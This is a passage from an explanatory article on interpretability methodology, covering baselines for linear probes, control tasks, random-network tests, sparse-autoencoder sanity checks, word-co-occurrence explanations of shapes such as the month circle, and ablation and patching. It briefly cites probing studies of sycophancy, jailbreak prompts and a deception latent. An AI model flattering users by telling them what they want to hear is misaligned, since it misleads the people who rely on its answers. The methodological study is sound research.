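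The weights $w$ are a linear probe that gets every label right, and the formula works for any $y$, including one generated by coin tosses. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can generally separate 500 calm and agitated messages perfectly. It can also generally separate the same messages by whether the sender's birthday is an even date. Adding examples beyond the number of dimensions reduces the problem only slowly. If the points have no accidental alignments, a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labellings of $2(d+1)$ examples, which is 8,194 messages for Llama.

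A probe can memorise labels assigned by coin toss, so its accuracy on the training examples is no evidence. Accuracy on held-out messages, which the probe has not seen, is much better evidence, because such a probe would get only about 50% of them right. But held-out accuracy is noisy. With 100 held-out messages, the standard deviation from guessing alone is 5 percentage points. A team that tried all 32 layers and reported the best could expect about 60% from guessing if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. The remedy is to choose the layer using the training data and test it once on the held-out messages.

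Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did it this way. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and ran them through Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They chose layer 11 using 80% of the descriptions and tested the probe once on the other 800. The results show how much the choice of baseline matters:

| Method | Accuracy | Explanation that a clearly better probe rules out |
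|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the same emotion | 10% | Some labels are more common than others |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | The procedure finds patterns in anything |
| Word counts | 54.6% | Single words give the label away |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% | The model's lookup table already contains the information |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% | |

The layer-11 probe beats guessing by 54 points, but word counts alone beat it by 45. The 9-point difference is probably real, since its standard deviation is about 2.4 points with 800 test examples. So the network's layers do add something, but only about a sixth of what a comparison with chance would suggest.

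### Baselines that take minutes

The majority-class baseline always gives the most common answer. It matters most when the labels are lopsided. If 95 of 100 messages are harmless, calling them all harmless is 95% accurate. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the proportion of positive examples.

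For the shuffled-label baseline, the team shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and repeats every later step. If the score stays well above chance, the procedure itself is producing it, for example because the team picked the best layer using the test data. Shuffling doesn't detect another common fault, which is having paraphrases of the same message in both the training and test sets. A probe can then score well on the real labels by recognising the message. Shuffling gives the paraphrases different labels, which removes this advantage, so the baseline score falls to about chance. The team has to keep all paraphrases of a message in the same set.

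Word counts are the most revealing of the simple baselines. The usual version, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by $\log(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a set of 4,000 texts, a word found in 40 of them gets a weight of 4.6, and a word found in all of them gets 0. A simple classifier then learns from these numbers without a language model. In the emotion dataset, one "grateful" description contains the word "thankful" and one "afraid" description starts with "I was scared". But "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", which is labeled "angry", has no such clue.

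For some properties that matter to AI safety, word counts do nearly as well as probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF, a weighted word count, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), because slurs and stock attack phrases are distinctive. It does less well on sentiment, where a negative word can be part of praise, as in "not bad". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) looks for activations linked to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. For Gemma 3 12B, word counts scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

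*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions into six levels, from recalling a fact to creating something new. Guessing the level gives 16.7% accuracy, but TF-IDF, a weighted word count, gives 73%. This is presumably because teachers use different verbs at each level, such as "list" and "design".

A tie with word counts doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. A model that understands toxicity and one that only detects slurs would get the same score on a dataset where every toxic text contains a slur. To tell them apart, the team needs texts in which the words mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 such texts to test whether activations reveal what a request requires, for instance whether carrying it out would affect the outside world. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the property 79%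 of the time, while counts of word sequences and a sentence-embedding model each did so about 62% of the time. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that probes significantly outperformed word counts when both were trained on synthetic data and tested on separate datasets.

A calmness study could include pairs like "I panicked, then calmed down" and "I calmed down, then panicked". Both sentences contain the same words, so any count of single words gives them the same score. A probe that tells them apart must be using something other than single-word counts.

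When a paper reports an ordering instead of categories, a sentiment score is a better baseline. It is one number for how positive a text is, and free software computes it. Suppose the positions of messages along the calmness line have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings of calm, and both have a correlation of 0.8 with sentiment. The correlation that remains after allowing for sentiment is

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)}} = \frac{0.06}{0.36} \approx 0.17$$

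In that case, the calmness line is mostly a line from unpleasant to pleasant.

### What the input embeddings already contain

A team can also train the probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has run. Bollepally and colleagues averaged these over the whole text. If the token $w$ has the embedding $e_w$ and occurs $c_w$ times in a text of $T$ tokens, the average is

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_w c_w e_w$$

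This baseline depends only on the token counts, so it makes sense that it scored within 0.1 points of TF-IDF. Embeddings do have one advantage, because training tends to place "livid" near "furious", so a probe may classify "livid" correctly even if the word never occurs in the labelled examples. If a probe on a deeper layer does no better than one on the input embeddings, it gives no reason to think that the network computes the property.

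### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Because the tags are random, the probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure, called selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

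A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. In a harder task, finding which other word in the sentence a word depends on, the same kind of probe did better on the control (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%). Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method for restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

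Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on parts of speech (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher because word identities are easier to recover there.

There are good objections to this test. The control task gives a word the same tag everywhere, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best possible model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task is a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the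 opposite. Control accuracy also depends on the activations as well as the probe, because any assignment of tags to words is easier to learn when the activations identify every word clearly. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it can't establish what the activations contain.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This takes fewer bits when the probe can learn a rule from a few examples than when it has to memorise the labels.

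Control tasks are useful beyond grammar. Researchers can identify the most likely shortcut and build a control that either leaves only that shortcut or removes it. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

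### The dead salmon

An untrained network is the baseline that takes the most work, because the team has to repeat the entire analysis, preferably many times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues for this baseline with a comparison from brain imaging.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Such a scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and tests each for activity. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, 130 voxels will look active on average even when there is no brain activity. On a blog that Stanford Law School quotes, Bennett recalled finding three voxels that looked active side by side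 along the midline of the salmon's brain.

No active clusters remained once the team corrected for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 130,000. According to *Go Figure*, a paper on neuroscience images, people often cite the study as proof that brain imaging is unreliable, but the study's message was only that researchers should make the correction.

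Méloux and colleagues call it a "dead salmon" when a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In their simplest example, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations, as it did in the salmon study.

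Probing is a harder case, and here the comparison with the fish breaks down. The salmon's active voxels were noise, but a random network's activations really do contain information about the text. Suppose a probe $w$ can read a label from an input $x$, and a layer multiplies $x$ by a random invertible matrix $A$. Then

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ax) = w \cdot x$$

so a different linear probe can read exactly the same label from the output. Real layers also bend the space, which loses some information, but networks like BERT add each layer's output to its input, so a good deal of the input survives. If the embeddings are random too, the average over a sentence is still a sum of one fixed vector per token, weighted by the counts. An untrained network is therefore something like a scrambled word count, and correcting for multiple tests won't make its accuracy go away.

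### Testing against random networks

To test a probe, Méloux and colleagues run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ networks with random weights. If the trained network scores $T_{\text{obs}}$ and the random ones score $T_1, \dots, T_B$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The numerator is 1 plus the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. That is also the smallest p-value the formula can give.

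With 20 random networks, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the trained network's lead. If even one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. Twenty networks are therefore just enough to pass the conventional threshold of 0.05, provided the team runs only one test. If the team tests each of BERT's 12 layers separately, dividing 0.05 by 12 gives a threshold of about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. The team can use fewer networks by taking the best layer of each one, trained or random, and comparing those scores in a single test.

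Méloux and colleagues used 100 random networks, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.0099. They ran the test on three tasks.

The first test was for sentiment in BERT. The researchers averaged each layer's activations across each of 1,000 film-review sentences, then trained linear probes on these averages to separate positive sentences from negative ones. They did this ten times, each time training on 900 sentences and testing on the other 100. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks, though the trained model's lead grew in the later layers.

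In this fairly typical set-up, a probe score "well above chance" was no evidence of learning. BERT may still represent sentiment, however. Its activations have 768 dimensions, and a linear probe with that many dimensions can fit practically any labelling of 900 training sentences. Unless the researchers constrained the probes strongly, overfitting may have hidden much of what the trained layers contain.

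For parts of speech, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on individual words from 500 sentences. The trained model's accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Only those layers did significantly better than the random networks, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over a majority-class guess. Méloux and colleagues add that the other layers also contain the information, much of which is already available in the token embeddings.

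The last task repeated an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from activations for the places' names. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, a probe on the raw embeddings had an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered $R^2$, to about 0.38 at the last one. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer ($Z \approx 25$).

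$Z$ is the trained network's lead over the average random network, divided by the standard deviation among the random networks. A value of 25 shows clearly that training matters, but the improvement may still be small. For example, if the random networks' $R^2$ values had a standard deviation of 0.004, a $Z$ of 25 would be a gain of 0.1. The finding therefore holds in a weaker form, since the model's later layers do add to the map, but a large part of it was already available at the input because of how people write about places.

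The meaning of these tests depends on what the team randomises. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers tests whether the layers contribute anything. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomly rotating the activations, which takes little compute, but by the equation above a linear probe's weights can be rotated to match. A rotation is therefore a useful control for claims about individual neurons but not for ordinary linear probes.

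### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of directions, usually called latents, so researchers often have a language model label them. The language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "names of bridges". Researchers can score the explanation with a method called fuzzing, in which a language model is given passages with some tokens highlighted and uses the explanation to judge which highlights are correct. A high score is supposed to mean that the latent has a clear meaning.

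Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on several randomised versions. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in another they kept the trained embeddings but randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that "bridge" had a different vector every time it occurred. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

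The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores seem to depend heavily on each word having a consistent vector, which randomised networks provide just as well as trained ones.

Other interpretability researchers replied that the automatic scoring explains part of this. A latent that is active only on the word "file" is very easy to describe and check, and SAEs trained on random networks have many such latents. Two SAEs can therefore have similarly high average scores even when their latents respond to very different things.

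Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the reply. For each latent they computed the entropy of its activity over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $w$. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there stand for more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low. The overlap in scores also depends on size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores separated trained from random quite well. The researchers say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs find nothing beyond what is in a random network. Their result counts against the average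 score as evidence, so a preprint that relies on it to argue that a latent represents deception should show that the latent responds to deceptive passages with no words in common.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the latents' directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the weights that determine when each latent is active. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The baselines scored close to normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

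The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models tested, 0.6 is almost 29 standard deviations above the mean for random directions. An SAE can learn a lot within that limit, so its good scores don't show that random directions are just as good.

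The team's experiment with artificial data is more damaging because they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions and trained four types of SAE to recover them. When all directions were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, a popular recent design, came close to only 3 of the 3,200.

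## Does the shape come from the model or from the text it learned?

If a trained network arranges the months in a circle and the same network with random weights does not, then training produced the circle. But the network may only have picked up which months appear together in text. January and February often appear in the same passages, January and July less often, and a program that only counts such pairs also produces a circle. The circle is then real, stable and learned, but it is weak evidence about how a language model handles the calendar. Researchers first ran into this problem with word analogies.

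### King, man, woman, queen

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described a fast method, later known as word2vec, for computing a vector for every word in a large collection of text. They pointed out that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". To measure how often this works, they wrote 19,544 questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" and accepted only the exact word they expected.

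The program leaves the words of the question out of its search, an important rule that the paper mentions in brackets. If the question is "man is to woman as king is to what?", the program can't answer "king".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, dropped the rule. The nearest word was then the one the sum started from ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases, and the question's second word ("woman") in another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, tested Mikolov's questions on a standard set of vectors, and accuracy fell from 74% with the rule to 21% without it.

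The rule had also distorted a debate about prejudice. A famous example of bias in word vectors was "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Without the rule, the answer is "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". "He is to doctor as she is to what?" gives "nurse" with the rule and "doctor" without it. Nissim and colleagues still accept that word vectors contain gender bias, because there is better evidence for it.

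Some algebra explains why the sum so rarely leaves its starting point. Call the starting word $b$ (king) and the target $b^*$ (queen), and give every word vector length 1. Let $o_a$ be the step from man to woman and $o_b = b^* - b$ the step from king to queen. The sum $b + o_a$ is closer to queen than to king if

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* > (b+o_a)\cdot b, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad o_a\cdot o_b > 1 - b\cdot b^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\|o_b\|^2$$

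If both steps have the same length, the cosine between them has to be above 0.5, so they must point within 60 degrees of each other. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured these cosines in word2vec for 40 relations, and the averages were much lower:

| Type of relation | Mean cosine between steps | The same with mismatched pairs | Pairing consistency (chance is 0.5) |
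|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as singular to plural | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation, such as "teach" to "teacher" | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts, such as country to capital | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning, such as synonyms and opposites | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The mismatched steps, from France to Beijing and from China to Ottawa, are also somewhat parallel, simply because the countries lie in one region of the space and the capitals in another. Pairing consistency accounts for this by measuring the probability that two correct steps are more parallel than two mismatched ones.

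So the grammatical part of the original finding survived, but the part about facts barely survived. Linzen's baseline results are also mixed. Under the usual rule, returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word answered 70% of plural questions correctly, because "bananas" lies close to "banana". But averaged over all categories, this shortcut got only about 24% right, compared with 60% for the full method, so the added step does carry information.

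### Parallelograms from counts

Simple counts can also explain why the steps are parallel at all. The usual measure of how strongly two words attract each other is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would if they were independent. Suppose "beard" is three times as likely to occur near "man" as near "woman", and also three times as likely near "king" as near "queen". Then

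$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{beard}, \text{king}) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{beard}, \text{queen}) = \log 3 = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{beard}, \text{man}) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{beard}, \text{woman})$$

If the two differences match for every word, not just "beard", the full lists of PMI values satisfy king − man + woman = queen exactly. Word2vec vectors are roughly a compressed version of those lists, so the pattern carries over to them.

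*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives linear analogies from a model in which each word is a bundle of attributes, such as royal or female, and each attribute affects the surrounding words independently. The analogies persist under a lot of noise, and even when the pairs that make them up, such as king and queen, are removed from the co-occurrence counts.

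Explanations that trace the shape to the text can also fail. An earlier theory of word analogies required a certain paraphrase relation among the four words of an analogy. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested this in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* and found that real text doesn't show that relation.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended this approach to circles, lines and maps. Their argument starts from the finding that word2vec-like methods choose vectors $w_i$ whose products approximate a table of normalised counts:

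$$w_i\cdot w_j \approx M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This is close to the PMI. If two months occur together twice as often as chance, $M$ is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. With enough dimensions, and if $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, the products match the table exactly. The table then fixes every length and angle, and so the whole shape apart from its orientation. (Real tables do have negative eigenvalues, and the paper includes a version of the argument for them.)

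The next assumption is symmetry, meaning that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between two months, so January and March have the same value as June and August. This holds well in Wikipedia, with some scatter.

A toy example with four seasons shows what follows. Say that $M$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

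$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Multiplying it by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives the same vector back, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and so is $(0, 1, 0, -1)$. The other two eigenvectors are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 1.8, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 0.2.

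To get the coordinates of the words, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. PCA subtracts the average first, which removes $(1,1,1,1)$. The two strongest remaining directions put the seasons at

$$\text{winter } (0.71, 0), \quad \text{spring } (0, 0.71), \quad \text{summer } (-0.71, 0), \quad \text{autumn } (0, -0.71)$$

The four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The last eigenvector adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have found the same shape in language models' representations of the months.

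For twelve months, place month $j$ at the angle $\theta_j = 2\pi j/12$, and write $C(d)$ for the value of $M$ at an interval of $d$ months. Then

$$\sum_j C(j-i)\cos\theta_j = \lambda\cos\theta_i, \qquad \lambda = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}$$

and the same holds with sine in place of cosine. This works because $C(d) = C(-d)$, so the contributions from months before and after $i$ balance. A cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue make a circle.

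Symmetry guarantees only that the coordinates are waves. The circle appears in the first two principal components only if the wave that goes round once a year is also the strongest, as it is when co-occurrence falls off steadily with distance. If the 0.4 were for opposite seasons and the 0 for neighbouring ones, the first principal component would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

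The predicted circle closely matches both word vectors from Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) got a circle without using a neural network. They recorded which month names occur in each chunk of Wikipedia text as twelve columns of zeros and ones, ran PCA on the columns, and plotted the first two components.

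### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, so the table has ends and the waves fit between them. The first component runs from early years to late ones, and the second bends the line into an arc, much like the arc PCA makes from a random walk. Karkada and colleagues also found kinks in the curve at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry breaks down there.

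For places, the interval becomes a distance on the map. The slowest waves run across the country, one roughly east to west and one roughly north to south. A linear probe can combine such waves to read off longitude and latitude, and adding faster waves makes the probe more precise. The researchers compared this prediction with word vectors and model activations for 48 US states. The patterns agree, but the evidence is weaker than for the months. The researchers chose the two constants in the formula by eye, and for Gemma they left out the strongest component because it only reflected how many tokens a state's name has.

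Other work supports the general point about places. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that word vectors that ignore context already account for 50–59% of the variation in the coordinates of places worldwide, though probes on Llama 2 reach about 90%. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the symmetry argument and derives a sphere for stars and other celestial objects, matching one researchers had recently found in language models.

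### Erasing the link between months

If the circle comes from how often months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. According to their abstract, Karkada and colleagues removed all sentences in which two months co-occur. The appendix describes a milder change. They left the text alone and set the table entry for every pair of months to 0, the value for independent words. (Deleting the sentences would also have changed other counts, such as how often "snow" occurs near "January".)

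The months still formed a circle in the right order. The vocabulary had 25,000 words, so the table had 625 million entries, and the researchers had set only 144 of them to zero. Vectors with enough dimensions could have reproduced those zeros, but these had only 1,000, which is enough to capture the table's strongest patterns but not every detail. One of those patterns is the time of year, which affects many words besides the months. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and words like these put the months in order.

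To check this explanation, the researchers built vectors from a tiny table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with the month-to-month entries again set to zero. The months still formed a circle. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order.

This result weakens a preprint's argument that a model must have worked out a structure for itself because the relevant words never appear together in its training text. The structure can still come from the text if enough other words link them. However, the experiment used word vectors, and the team didn't retrain a language model on altered text.

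### Hierarchies

The same reasoning applies to the hierarchies at the centre of the dispute over right angles in Gemma. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, May 2026) starts from a measurement of how often two words occur together. On average, this frequency falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet's tree of categories.

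Take four words, "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", and suppose $M$ is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 within animals or within plants, and 0.1 between an animal and a plant. The eigenvectors of this table are

$$(1,1,1,1)\colon 1.6 \qquad (1,1,-1,-1)\colon 1.2 \qquad (1,-1,0,0)\colon 0.6 \qquad (0,0,1,-1)\colon 0.6$$

After the overall average, the strongest direction separates animals from plants. The next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for any regular binary tree in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

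They then sampled thousands of small trees from WordNet and measured how closely the main directions in the real vectors matched the predicted directions. For a baseline, they shuffled the vectors among the words. Both word2vec's vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the prediction much better than the shuffled vectors.

Their other baseline concerns the right angles. They built vectors from the fitted exponential curve alone and ran Park's split-sample test on them. The cosines came out near 0, as they do for Gemma, while cosines with shuffled parents were far from 0. Shuffled parents are a weak control, as the earlier dispute showed. More importantly, an artificial table of counts passes the test that shuffled vectors had failed, so word counts can explain the part of the right-angle finding that random data couldn't.

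Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a concept vector should do. Nava and Wyart explain them without that assumption, but their proofs cover only word2vec-style vectors. They observed the match with Gemma but did not prove it, and their tests leave out ambiguous words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a partial reason why simple word co-occurrence counts carry over to large models. It reports that the average effect of attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens, correlates strongly with word co-occurrence.

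### Asking for a prediction that counts don't make

When a paper reports a shape, these results suggest checking whether it predicts anything that word statistics do not. A reader can do a rough version of this check in an afternoon by downloading ready-made word vectors, running the paper's own analysis on the vectors for the paper's words, and seeing whether the shape appears. If it does, the reader can look for a further prediction in the paper and check whether the paper reports a test of it.

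For example, word counts can account for the positions of the seven days on the weekday ring, but not for what lies between them. If the ring represents continuous time, late Tuesday should lie part of the way to Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using Llama 3.1 8B and sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". The clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Weekdays in ordinary web text also clustered at the seven positions and left the gaps empty. On this evidence, the ring is seven separate points in calendar order rather than a continuous dial.

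The word "May" gives the opposite result. In word vectors it lies off the circle, because "may" is also a common verb. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion in Gemma when the prompt was only the month's name. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers. A fixed word vector can't change with context, so here the model adds something.

A team that reports a calmness line could look for a similar effect. Words on a scale from "panic" to "serene" probably co-occur more with their neighbours on the scale. If so, co-occurrence counts alone predict an ordered arc. But the phrase "the calm before the storm" is uneasy even though it contains a soothing word. If the model places the phrase toward the agitated end and averaged word vectors do not, the team has found something beyond word statistics.

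Some shapes do not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than any other. The network still formed a map, from which a linear probe could locate cities held out of the probe's training with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The map came from the answers the network had to learn, which are easy to compute from coordinates.

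A shape can come from the training text and still be present in the model. A language model learns about months only from text, so the circle had to come from there in some form. Knowing the source also doesn't settle whether the model uses the shape. Mistral 7B relies on its weekday ring to answer questions about dates, even though counts of how often words appear together may well explain why the ring is there. Those counts also reflect the world. Writers mention "December" and "snow" together because it snows in December. But if the text can explain a shape, we can't infer from the shape alone that the model has something more impressive, such as a special mechanism for storing hierarchies or an inner sense of time.

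## Does the model use what the probe found?

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read a property from a model's activations, but the model may never use that property. GPT-2, for example, does not seem to use its weekday ring. In image-recognition networks, *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes identify and the neurons whose removal harms the network.

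In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses his tips can forecast prices well. The forecasts contain only information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe can find accurate information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that an activation pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use it, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. For example, if a model has absorbed a popular myth, a pattern that represents its beliefs should mark the myth as true.

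### Removing, adding and swapping

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers change the pattern and watch the output. **Ablation** removes it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

If ablating the calmness direction stops a model from soothing upset users but leaves its other abilities intact, the model probably relied on something along that direction.

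Removing a random direction instead is too weak a control, because it can change the activation far less than removing the calmness direction does. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.02%. If the calmness direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the activation, ablating it removes 9%. A fair control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the part the ablation removed. Replacing the value along $v$ with its average instead of zero also helps. If calm messages score 21 along $v$ and agitated ones 19, setting both to 20 erases the difference without the much larger change, unrelated to calm, that comes from setting both to 0.

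**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activation, giving $h + \alpha v$. It shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it normally does, because a large enough $\alpha$ produces activations that no real text would. The basic control is a random direction of the same length, which Sakata and colleagues used when they edited parent concepts. The team should also test the steered model on unrelated tasks. If steering toward calm halves the model's arithmetic score, the calm replies may only result from general damage to the model.

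**Activation patching** copies a value from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers save part of the network's activation from the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris", that part matters for recalling where landmarks are. To patch only one direction, they swap only the value along it:

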